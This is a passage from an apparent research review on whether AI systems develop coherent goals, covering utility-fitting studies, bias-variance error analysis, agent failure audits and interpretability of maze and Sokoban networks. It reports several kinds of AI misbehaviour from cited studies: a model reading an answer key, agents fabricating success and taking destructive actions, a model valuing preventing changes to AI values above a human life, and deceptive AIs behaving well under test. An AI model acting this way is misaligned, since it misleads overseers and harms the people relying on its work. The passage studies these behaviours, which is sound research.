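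These are good reasons not to use human history to estimate how often trained systems will end up with unintended goals. Price and Jones's explanation for why organisms rely on substitutes also applies poorly to AI. An organism never sees its final fitness, whereas training scores each attempt soon after it ends, and a language model's training data includes text about graders and rewards. A language model might therefore come to have its score as a goal more easily than an animal would come to have fitness as one, which would be a form of *reward-seeking*. But Soares and Yudkowsky's basic point doesn't depend on evolution, because gradient descent could produce the simulated mouse that always goes right as easily as the one that looks for cheese.

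Contraception is good evidence that natural selection didn't give humans the goal of maximizing fitness, but it isn't evidence that selection gave them no single goal. A creature that cared only about sweetness would be indifferent to its descendants and still have one sharply defined terminal goal. Soares and Yudkowsky's warning depends only on the first conclusion, which is compatible with the convergence claim because a sharply defined agent can have a goal that nobody intended. The conclusion that selection gave humans no single goal would count directly against the convergence claim.

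DragonGod argues for the second conclusion in the 2023 essay *Contra "Strong Coherence"*. The essay calls an agent strongly coherent if it makes all its decisions as if maximizing one fixed utility function. DragonGod sees no sign of this in humans or other animals, whose values seem to be influences activated by particular contexts. The essay suggests that strong coherence may even be "anti-natural" for general intelligence.

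The animal experiments give this only limited support, because hunger and future options explain some of the inconsistency, and an animal that chooses consistently could still have several motives. Everyday human life supports it better. The same person will give up sleep for a child, comfort for status and status for safety, and how much of one she gives up for another often depends on her mood and who she is with. Happiness can be called her single goal only if whatever she chooses counts as happiness. Status fails as a single goal because people often knowingly sacrifice it.

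A defender of the convergence claim can answer that humans are far from any limit. A brain uses about 20 watts and can't rewrite itself, and for much of human history nobody had written down what consistent preferences would be. All three could be different for an AI. But humans went to the Moon without their motives having converged on a single goal, so a system can become very capable before any pressure toward one has taken full effect.

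## Whether language models' preferences become coherent

Researchers can compare language models that differ widely in capability, which they can't do with jays. Developers release models in many sizes, and researchers can ask them all the same questions. If greater capability makes preferences more coherent, a utility function should fit the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones.

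### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether 23 language models had coherent preferences. The newest models were from the end of 2024. They listed 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked each model which of two it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so they asked about only some, concentrating on those whose ranking was still uncertain.

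They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows the model to waver. The predicted probability that it chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] ),

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. To take invented numbers, suppose the fall in poverty has an average utility of 1 and the kayak 0.5, each with a variance of 0.25. The model should then choose the fall in poverty 76% of the time. If the kayak's average were −0.5, the figure would be 98%.

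Some utility function fits any record of choices, so coherence is better measured by how well the fitted utilities predict comparisons left out of the fit. Mazeika and colleagues found that this accuracy rose steadily with a model's score on MMLU, an exam-style test of general knowledge. Preference cycles also became rarer, falling below 1% of sampled trios of options in the largest models. Random answers would produce cycles in a quarter of trios, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular.

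Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at its expected utility, even when they had to supply the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" was roughly the average of the utilities of the possible candidates, weighted by the chances the model gave them. When models supplied the probabilities, the correlation between a model's MMLU score and its error was −0.68, so the score accounts for a little under half of the variation in error between models.

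These results are the best evidence from language models so far for the convergence claim, although they concern only choices. They also suggest that most of the improvement comes early. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure on seven newer models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* and predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices on average. The figure was 93.6% for the small Qwen3.5 9B and 95.6% for the larger Qwen3.6 Plus, so greater size added about two percentage points on this test.

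The evidence for completeness is weaker than the evidence for transitivity. Larger models choose more decisively, which Mazeika and colleagues take as a sign of completeness. When GPT-4o was undecided, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". The researchers treat this as a way of expressing indifference and average over both orders, which makes the utilities fit better. But a forced choice can't distinguish indifference from what Thornley calls a preferential gap, because the owner of the egg and the album, who has such a gap, would also answer if she had to.

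The fitted utilities of different models also grew more alike as the models became more capable. The models learned from overlapping text, and Mazeika and colleagues favour this explanation for the similarity. The result would be more striking if the models had been trained on unrelated data.

### Seven versions of the same outcome

A utility function is more useful if it extends to outcomes that weren't on the original list. Someone who prefers a decent generator to a kayak should also prefer an excellent generator to a kayak. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested models on this kind of inference. They took outcomes from the *Utility Engineering* list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write a "ladder" of seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, with the original in the middle. They checked the ladders and kept 100. They then had the models compare every version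 with 30 fixed alternatives, running 20 trials per pair, half with the options in each order.

Each model therefore produced 3,000 curves, each showing how often the seven tiers of one ladder beat one alternative. A curve is *strictly monotone* if the win rate never falls from one tier to the next. Suppose seven generators, from worst to best, beat the kayak this many times out of 20:

| Curve | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 | Tier 6 | Tier 7 |
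|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 15 | 18 |
| Fails | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 9 | 15 | 18 |

The lower curve fails only because the fifth generator wins one trial fewer than the fourth.

Ajayi and colleagues tested six models both with and without *reasoning*, meaning that the model writes out its thoughts before answering. The shares of curves that passed were:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
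|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Model size did not predict coherence. Mini did better than the larger Standard model both with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, passed on 60.0% of its curves without reasoning. From Nano to Standard, the score rose by 16 points without reasoning and by 0.4 points with it. Ajayi and colleagues conjecture that small models may gain coherence from distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's outputs, but they didn't test this.

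Reasoning affected scores more than size did in the GPT-5.4 family, raising them by 17 to 33 points. That gives the convergence claim some support, because a system that uses more computation on a choice has more opportunity to detect a conflict with its other preferences. But reasoning lowered GLM-4.5's score by almost nine points, so the effect isn't general.

The lower curve shows that the test is harsh. On average, a curve that never falls accounts for 93% of the variation in the models' win rates, so most failures must be fairly small departures from a rising trend. But the test is also too easy in one way, because a completely flat curve passes, whether the model always prefers the kayak or always answers "A". Opus 4.6 has the highest score, but its average curves were notably flat. With reasoning on, only 58% of them showed a statistically reliable trend, the lowest share of any model.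 Some of its passes may therefore come from preferences so one-sided that no generator on the ladder could change the answer. Those preferences could be perfectly coherent, but they give the model little chance to fail the test.

The researchers also ran every trial at a temperature of zero, where a model nearly always gives its most likely answer. If a model doesn't reason first, ten repetitions of one prompt should mostly produce the same reply, so the 20 trials may provide little more information than two.

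Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders and then got the best score, which might reflect a shared sense of what counts as a small improvement. GPT-5.5 did most of the checking, although people reviewed the ladders and picked out 35 for revision. Disagreement about the order of the tiers can't explain most of the failures, though, because models shown two tiers of the same ladder side by side picked the higher one between 91% and 99% of the time.

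Ajayi and colleagues also report that coherence was lowest for outcomes involving religion and personal freedom, and suggest that the models are reproducing real disagreements in their training text. This explanation is plausible, but the religion result is based on only one ladder and the personal freedom result on three.

### Why both studies can be right

A failure rate of 41% looks incompatible with a cycle rate below 1%, but the two figures count different things. A curve has seven tiers and therefore 21 pairs of tiers, and one pair in the wrong order is enough to make it fail. GPT-5.4 Standard with reasoning failed on 41.4% of its curves. If each of those had a single pair in the wrong order, the share of wrong pairs would be

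0.414 / 21 ≈ 2%.

Some curves will have had more than one, but the order of magnitude is close to that of the cycle rate in *Utility Engineering*. The ladders also test for inconsistency where it is most likely, because neighbouring tiers are nearly equal in value. Three outcomes drawn at random from a list that includes both an asteroid impact and a gift of $10 will rarely include two that are nearly equal in value.

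The studies also differ in what the fitted utilities have to predict. In *Utility Engineering*, the held-out questions are new pairs of outcomes already used in the fit. Each outcome has its own utility, which can account for any quirk in how the model reads its description. Suppose the word "brand-new" makes a model overrate a generator. If the list contains only one generator, the fit gives it a higher utility and predicts every choice that involves it. But if the word appears only in the fourth tier of a ladder of increasingly good generators, the model may choose that generator over the kayak, yet choose the kayak over the better generator in the fifth tier. The model may still prefer the fifth-tier generator when it compares the two generators directly, which would make its preferences circular.

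In principle someone could exploit this with a money pump. A defender can invoke Arbital's exception for harmless inconsistencies, because the loss is small and nobody may ever make the necessary offers. Under Nayebi's theorems, a capable agent can also misjudge close calls. But then the fitted utilities reliably predict a model's choices only when the options differ enough in utility. They can predict that the model will put a life before a kayak, but not which of two similar policies it will favour.

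### One ranking or several

Fits like the one in *Utility Engineering* treat inconsistency as random noise around a single ranking. If that is right, a language model that chooses A over B and B over C, each at least half the time, should choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. Waite's grey jays violated this condition when choosing between raisins.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) found in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that language models violate it too. They gave seven open-weight models 50 items in each of four tasks, and in nearly all cases the violations were too large for any single ranking with independent noise to explain. In one task, the model chose whom a runaway car should kill. GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly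 preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete.

The researchers then fitted a mixture, which assumes that a model draws one of several rankings at random and answers according to it. This often predicted held-out choices better than a single ranking did. Fitting the answers to the car dilemmas took the equivalent of 4.9 rankings for DeepSeek-R1 14B, one for Gemma 4 31B, and 2.6 for a sample of humans. Chawla and colleagues describe a model with several rankings as a parliament of perspectives, which recalls Wentworth's committee of subagents. But fitting OLMo 3 7B's answers about which of two American cities has more people also took 4.9 rankings. Competing values can hardly explain variation on a factual question, so some of the variation must come from how models retrieve and compare information.

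A model's ranking of outcomes can also change with its task. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini kept nearly the same utilities when the researchers translated the questions, reworded them or placed them in software logs. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and compared these choices with their answers to the question alone. The order of the 50 outcomes stayed broadly the same, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between settings. But on average 61% of a model's outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings.

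The rates at which models traded one outcome for another shifted further. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across tasks was 2.47 times the lowest. A model that treats one outcome as worth two of another when it writes an essay may treat it as worth about five when it writes a Reddit post. This undermines some of the most widely noticed results in *Utility Engineering*, such as the estimate that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Such estimates come from models answering bare questions and may not hold when models do other tasks.

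Of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 varied most between settings and Llama 3.1 8B least, the opposite of what the convergence claim implies. Claude ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death in six of seven world regions when writing a school essay, but in none in the news, Reddit and bare-question settings. However, Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its estimate of what the user wants. A more capable model may vary more simply because it is better at adapting to the task.

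Personas have an even larger effect. Mazeika and colleagues had a language model answer as various American politicians. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with those as Donald Trump. One set of weights can therefore produce several orderly sets of preferences with little in common. A defender of the convergence claim could say that the character is the agent and the model is only the machinery that runs it. An observer would then need to know which character is active and how long it will last.

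Coherence may not last through a long session. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, cite several studies in which models' personas drifted during long dialogues and long autonomous tasks. In their own preliminary experiments on Gemma 3 27B, merely rejecting the model's answers made it more likely to break rules and raised the rate at which it read an answer key by 38 percentage points.

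These shifts might be reasonable responses to a new situation. That is harder to say of gain-loss framing, in which advice changes when someone describes the same odds as a chance of success instead of a chance of failure. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) reports the effect in all seven models it covers, though its size varies between model families. Psychologists described this bias in people decades ago, so humans can name it in advance. Arbital predicts that sufficiently optimized systems will have no inconsistencies of this kind that matter. Defenders of the prediction can answer that these models aren't optimized enough, but they can't cite the models as examples of it coming true.

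### From stated choices to behaviour

Answering "A" or "B" takes a model no effort, so Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models work harder for outcomes they say they prefer. They asked seven models for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won a competition. In one version of each prompt, the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other it came from the bottom third. Three other models judged the entries without knowing which version of the prompt had produced them.

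Across 8,400 pairs of prompts, the work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, and the confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6% includes an even split. The models could do better, because telling them directly how much good work mattered produced the better entry 76.8% of the time. The prize also had some effect, since entries written for a sponsor who promised to fund something generally harmful won only 40.5% of the time against entries written with no sponsor.

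A ranking that predicts about 94% of a model's stated choices predicted almost nothing about its effort. Perhaps the models didn't believe in the sponsor, although their reaction to harmful causes suggests that they took the prizes somewhat seriously. They may also have learned that good work shouldn't depend on who benefits, in which case equal effort would reflect a preference that the forced choices didn't measure. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched the donations they recommended and the requests they refused. Stated preferences may therefore influence a model's advice but not its effort.

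Other tests also show that preferences measured in one setting only partly predict choices in another. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option a little over 60% of the time, and smaller models did so less often. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares preferences fitted to models' stated choices with what the models do in the last round of a game, when they have no future moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model ended up with.

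### Training for consistency

Developers can train models to be coherent. Jhaveri and colleagues describe several recent projects that train models to respond the same way to prompts that differ only in an irrelevant cue, and others that stabilize a model's persona. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that their ladders could provide a reward for such training. If it works, it will confirm one part of Arbital's argument, that designers who notice an inconsistency will remove it. But the models would then be coherent because developers chose to reward coherence, and a model trained for other abilities might not acquire it.

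Training can also determine which preferences a model states. Mazeika and colleagues simulated an assembly of American citizens and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the assembly's answers to about 10,000 questions. On new questions, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. A fairly short course of training replaced many of the model's stated preferences, so they can't have been very firmly fixed. After training, its answers to open-ended questions matched its own top-ranked option slightly less often, 30.0% of the time compared with 36.6% before.

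## Whether the errors of stronger models are systematic or erratic

A system can have coherent preferences and still fail at what it is trying to do, so its errors are separate evidence about whether it is a sharply defined agent. A capable agent with a definite but unintended goal should fail in the same way each time, like a simulated mouse that keeps heading to the right when the cheese has been moved to the left. A system that has no definite goal, or can't keep to the one it has, should fail differently on different attempts.

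### A survey of experts

Sohl-Dickstein (2023), then a researcher at Google Brain, suspected that more intelligent things behave less coherently, and tested this by surveying 14 acquaintances. All had or were working toward a PhD and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them each listed one kind of entity: machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people, or institutions such as companies and governments. Five people, including the one who had listed the organisms, then ranked all 60 entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell anyone his hypothesis, and he shuffled the entries before each person began ranking.

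He described coherence to the rankers as how well an entity's behaviour could be explained as "trying to optimize a single fixed utility function", how well it fitted a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoided undermining itself. Within each category (living creatures, organizations and machine-learning models), the entities that one group ranked as more intelligent tended to be those that the other group ranked as less coherent. The models also ranked as far less coherent than living creatures of the same estimated intelligence.

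This looks like the opposite of what the convergence claim predicts, but the rankers agreed only about intelligence and differed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the question differently. Having a simple goal is different from not undermining oneself. A company with a hundred products has more complicated aims than it had with one, but it doesn't necessarily waste more effort. Sohl-Dickstein himself suggests that crows may be as coherent as sea anemones and only seem less so because people understand fewer of their actions.

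Commenters on the survey added that simple things have few chances to behave inconsistently. An oak tree seems coherent where it normally grows, but it wouldn't learn to pull a lever that gave it water. The choice of institutions may also have distorted the result. People rarely think of organizations that are neither clever nor well run, so the two qualities could seem opposed among the famous ones even if they are unrelated in general.

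The survey is therefore better evidence about how experts see intelligent entities than about how those entities behave. It still matters to the convergence claim, because the experts found it harder to sum up more intelligent entities by a single goal.

In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein also concluded that a superhuman AI is unlikely to pursue a misaligned goal effectively. A commenter on the essay points out that this assumes a more powerful agent must also be more coherent to harm a weaker one. By the survey's trend, people are less coherent than most animals, yet they destroy many animals' habitats. Jakub, in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, finds the arguments reasonable but too weak to support the conclusion.

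Sohl-Dickstein anticipates part of this objection. He suggests that an entity's effectiveness is roughly its capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. If capability rises from 10 to 100 while the coherent share falls from 90% to 50%, effectiveness still rises from 9 to 50. Training and markets presumably select for effectiveness, so they could favour a system that is less coherent than its rivals if it is capable enough.

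### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, with Sohl-Dickstein as a co-author, replaced opinions with measurements. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its average squared error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. *Error incoherence* is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes exactly the same mistake every time, and 1 if its answers vary but are right on average.

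Suppose a model tries to repair a program 30 times, and a particular test passes in 24 of the attempts. If a pass counts 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.8. The squared bias is then 0.2² = 0.04, the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the error incoherence is 0.16 / 0.20 = 0.8. The match with the pass rate is no coincidence. For a single test with pass rate *p*, below 1, the formula gives

p(1 − p) / [(1 − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p.

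On a single pass-or-fail test, error incoherence automatically rises as a model improves. A model that fails every time has an error incoherence of 0, even if it breaks the program in a different way on each attempt.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all current in the summer of 2025. The tasks included two multiple-choice exams, GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU, and 500 software repairs from the SWE-Bench benchmark. They also asked the models safety questions, such as how they felt about being disconnected. In the main GPQA analysis, models from Anthropic and OpenAI gave a probability for each option so they could express doubt.

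### Longer reasoning, more erratic errors

On all these tasks, error incoherence rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Hägele and colleagues call this their most robust finding. One commenter considered it trivial, because harder tasks take longer and lead to more mistakes. But if a model fails a task every time, its error is entirely bias, so harder tasks could instead have lowered incoherence.

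The researchers also compared attempts at the same question, which removes differences in difficulty. Attempts that ran longer than the median for that question were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much more erratic. The same was true of repairs that took more actions than usual.

This still doesn't show that long reasoning causes erratic errors, since confusion may also make a model reason for longer. When the researchers instead raised the models' reasoning budgets, accuracy improved, and error incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. That suggests that unusually long reasoning is partly a symptom of confusion.

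Averaging o4-mini's answers to GPQA questions also helped, because variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to 32, while bias stayed the same. This method works for exam questions, but an agent usually can't use it for actions that can't be undone, such as deleting a database.

*The Hot Mess of AI* reports that when Sonnet 4 was repeatedly asked a safety question about being disconnected, it switched between its two possible answers on almost every attempt. The researchers chose this question because its answers were among the most variable. One might expect steadier answers from a model with a firm goal of staying switched on, but what a model writes about being disconnected is weak evidence of what it would do.

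### Larger models

To study the effect of model size, Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long Qwen3 32B reasoned about them, and compared smaller and larger Qwen3 models on each group. Bias fell with size at a similar rate in every group. Variance also fell, but much more slowly on the questions that needed the longest reasoning. Larger models therefore had lower error incoherence on easy questions and higher error incoherence on the hardest. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern on MMLU, but Llama 3's error incoherence didn't rise with size on the hardest questions.

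An online critique, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that the paper's abstract emphasizes the cases where larger models did worse. Gemma's error incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly in the fifth. The critique treats the increases in Qwen3's incoherence as noise. Sohl-Dickstein agrees that the relationship is mixed and claims only that more intelligence doesn't consistently make errors more systematic. The data support that claim, but they don't show that larger models generally fail more erratically.

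The clearest effect of size comes from an artificial task. Researchers trained very small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to imitate an optimizer. The transformers had between 47,000 and 5 million adjustable numbers. The optimizer starts on the side of a long, narrow, four-dimensional valley and moves downhill in steps of fixed length. The networks learned to predict each next step from 20,000 such paths, then had to take 2,048 steps on their own.

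Larger networks finished closer to the bottom, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues infer that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. The usual worry about misaligned AI is the reverse, that systems will become skilled before they acquire the right goal.

According to the critique, however, the small networks failed because they lacked skill, not because they were aiming at something else. The training walks all led to the bottom, so the networks had little chance to learn a different goal. Each network also always chose its most likely output, so the variance came from different starting points, whereas on the exams it came from repeated attempts at the same question. The experiment shows that a network can aim at the right place on average and still miss it, but it can't show whether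 an AI trained on a wide range of tasks learns skills or goals first.

### A ratio that rises as errors shrink

Error incoherence can rise even while a model becomes more consistent. Take two invented models:

| Model | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| Stronger | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.01 | 0.9 |

The stronger model's error is a tenth as large, and its answers vary slightly less. Its error incoherence is nine times as high only because its bias has fallen much further than its variance. According to the critique, the measure has little to do with danger. In a similar example there, a model makes tiny errors that happen to be mostly variance, which is no reason to feel reassured. The critique's other example is a broken model that gives the same answer to everything and so counts as perfectly coherent.

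Another commenter objects that unpredictability can be good play. A perfect player of rock-paper-scissors chooses at random and would look erratic to anyone who scored its moves against a single right answer.

The critique objects mainly to the paper's conclusions. The paper's abstract suggests a future in which AIs sometimes cause "industrial accidents" but are less likely to consistently pursue a misaligned goal. The critique argues that experiments on exam questions and tiny networks can't support this forecast, and that the paper leaves out AIs that behave well under test to gain trust. Such an AI might make few errors, systematic or erratic, until it had an opportunity to act.

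Hägele and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect erratic behaviour. They argue that systems that optimize a fixed objective are a tiny fraction of all possible dynamical systems, so AI won't become one without considerable effort. According to the critique, systems that write grammatical English are just as rare, yet training produces them. Sohl-Dickstein agrees, and says his point was that developers have to work for every such property. But developers are already working hard to make AI succeed at long tasks, so the argument gives little reason to expect them to fail.

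Sohl-Dickstein conceded that the blog post accompanying the paper was sloppy, and he and his colleagues revised it to say that the measure covers only the make-up of errors, not how many errors a model makes or how consistent its successful attempts are. Another co-author agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency". The conference version of *The Hot Mess of AI* described models as becoming more incoherent the longer they reason, while the revised abstract describes their failures that way.

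He still defended the substance of the paper. He argued that companies are trying to reduce the total error and put no meaningful pressure on how it divides into bias and variance, so the nature of the remaining errors is worth studying. If a model has little bias, any unintended goal it pursues should differ between copies and change over time, which makes it less dangerous. A deceptive AI would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody wanted. He also trusts measured trends more than thought experiments as a guide to much more capable systems.

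The point about low bias is a good one for the tasks researchers measure. A system with excellent skills and one wrong goal would know how to achieve that goal, so its failures should look alike. One commenter making this argument still calls the paper's results extremely weak evidence about powerful AI. The point about deception is less convincing, because a deceptive AI's bias appears in the data only if the AI acts on its goal during the test.

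Hägele and colleagues also describe an exception in which developers reward the wrong thing, such as passing the tests instead of writing a correct program, and more training won't remove the resulting bias. For example, if this contributes a squared bias of 0.005 to the stronger model's errors, and the model's variance falls from 0.009 to 0.0001 as it improves further, its error incoherence falls to about 0.02 even if all its other bias disappears. The errors of a highly capable model trained on a flawed reward would then be almost entirely systematic.

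### Different failures under one number

Another online critic argues that error incoherence lumps together failures with different causes. An agent may read an important instruction early and lose track of it after thousands of words of other work. It may never look for information that a single question would have given it. Or it may have everything it needs and choose badly because its values are wrong.

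The critic suggests separating these cases by experiment. If repeating the instruction just before the decision corrects the behaviour, the agent had lost track of the instruction. If the agent behaves well when prompted to ask for more information, it had failed to seek that information itself. Any failures that remain would point to its values. The critic expects lost instructions to explain most of the rise in erratic errors over long tasks, but hasn't run the experiment.

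Some evidence suggests that newer agents lose instructions. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes agents that couldn't use their instructions effectively after *compaction*, in which a system condenses its earlier work to save space. But the paper also reports that the agents misjudged which feedback to act on and struggled to find new approaches when their hypotheses failed.

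These causes don't correspond exactly to bias and variance. An agent that never checks whether a file is in use will make the same mistake every time, so its carelessness counts as bias even if it has no unintended goal. An agent with two conflicting values might choose differently on each attempt, so its error would count as variance.

### Failures of newer agents

The models in *The Hot Mess of AI* are more than a year old, and later studies have mostly measured related quantities rather than the same ratio. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports that agents' consistency has improved more slowly than their accuracy. An agent that succeeds on 80% of independent attempts at a task will almost certainly succeed at least once in five attempts, but it will succeed all five times only about 33% of the time. Agents also tended to take similar kinds of actions on different runs,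 but in a different order.

Other studies find failures that recur across systems. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) audits eight combinations of a model and a *harness*, the software that connects a model to its tools, on 100 research tasks each. The most frequent failure pattern involved how agents checked their own work, and it appeared in 82.5% of the 800 analyses. All eight combinations had a similar overall pattern of failures, but they fabricated results at different rates. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) covers 6,028 attempts by three frontier models and finds that wrong facts, faulty algorithms and newly broken features were the main problems for all three. An AI judge labeled most of these failures, and it agreed only moderately with human experts.

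Broad categories can make failures look more uniform than they are. *ProbeAgent* (2026) sorted 961 failures in two ways. The largest of its eight fixed categories, incomplete work, contained 264 failures. When the failures were grouped by specific error instead, the largest group contained only 11. Some specific errors persisted when the model or the harness changed, so the failures weren't simply random. But someone who knows that an agent often leaves work unfinished still can't predict which part it will leave out.

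The recurring failures in these studies, getting facts wrong and neglecting to check one's work, look more like gaps in ability. None of the studies suggests that they come from a shared unintended goal. The gaps are systematic, but we can't infer from them what the agent is trying to achieve.

### Erratic failure and crisp success

A system can fail erratically and still be sharply defined. Suppose a chess program wins 999 of 1,000 games and loses one to a random fault. Its error incoherence is 0.999 by the pass-or-fail formula, but "it will win" is still an excellent prediction. Error incoherence describes only the program's errors and doesn't measure how predictable its successes are.

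Long tasks give a better reason for doubt. Hägele and colleagues point out that variance builds up over a series of actions unless something corrects it. Suppose each step of a walk adds an independent sideways error with variance *s*². If the walker never checks the route, the total deviation has a variance of 100*s*² after 100 steps. If the walker uses a landmark to remove half of the accumulated deviation before each new step, the variance never exceeds about 1.3*s*², however long the walk.

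An agent that steers toward a definite outcome should correct its course as it goes, like the second walker. If its errors become more erratic as a task goes on, it is probably correcting its course only partly. This counts against describing the 2025 models as pursuing definite outcomes over long tasks. However, models are completing longer tasks over time, which suggests that newer ones correct themselves better.

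Even reliable success wouldn't show what an agent's own goal is, just as the mouse's success didn't while the cheese stayed on the right. Scores can also hide what an agent did. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examines runs of 20 to 200 steps and finds that some runs scored as solved included irreversible, destructive actions. It also describes a recurring group of agents that fabricated success, which someone who saw only the scores could mistake for agents that had done the work.

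## Whether goals and search can be found inside trained networks

Scores and the world-model theorems cannot show whether an agent plans or what goal it is pursuing, so some researchers look inside networks for a planner and a representation of the goal. The most detailed experiments so far are on networks that play games.

### Reading and editing a network

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a simple formula, often a weighted sum, that researchers fit to predict some fact from these numbers. If a probe can predict from a chess network's activations where a rook will land two moves later, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it to choose a move.

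Researchers therefore also edit activations and watch what the network does. They can set some activations to zero, replace them with activations from a different input (*activation patching*), or add numbers that push a probe's reading toward a chosen answer. If a network that was about to go left now goes right, the edited activations affect its choice. Damage to almost any part of a network can make it perform worse, so researchers compare each edit with a random one or with the same edit elsewhere in the network.

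### A maze network with two targets

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), an early study of this kind, examined a network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training the cheese was always near the top right corner, so the network could have learned to look for cheese or to head for the corner. It learned some of both. In about 5,000 mazes with the cheese elsewhere, where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged, it reached the cheese 71% of the time. Three distances predicted its choice 82% of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the choice even after accounting for the length of the path. That would be odd if the network planned routes, but it makes sense if nearby cheese triggers a habit.

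Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 grids of activations at one point in the network track where the cheese is. When they replaced these with activations from mazes where the cheese was somewhere else, the network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the replacements came from mazes with the cheese in the same place. Raising a single activation out of 32,768 often sent the network to the corresponding part of the maze, though some parts couldn't be reached this way. Moving the real cheese steered the network better, so the network must track the cheese in other ways too.

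The maze experiment found a representation of a target in the network, but not of a route to it. It also found no single variable that set how much the network values cheese. Subtracting the activations associated with cheese made the network less likely to go there, but adding them didn't make it more likely. The network has two targets that guide it under different conditions, which is a small kludge. Going to either target earned the reward in training, so nothing pushed the network to settle on one. Defenders of the convergence claim can fairly make this point in reply, but it also means that more training on the same mazes might never have removed the kludge.

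### Plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a type of network that learns the game by reinforcement learning, without a built-in model of the rules or a built-in search procedure. It solves more levels if it has to wait a few steps before moving.

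Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes on such a network to predict whether a box would later leave each square, and in which direction. Probes that read the network's activations did far better than probes that read the board. Together, the predictions from the activations form routes that grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. If the network has to wait, the routes predict its later actions more accurately.

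The researchers then built 200 levels in which the network could walk by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box by either kind of route. The network normally takes the short route. They edited its activations to mark the short route as one it would never use and to point the first step toward the long one. Edits to the last layer made the network solve 98.8% of the walking levels and 80.6% of the box-pushing levels by the long route, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random edits.

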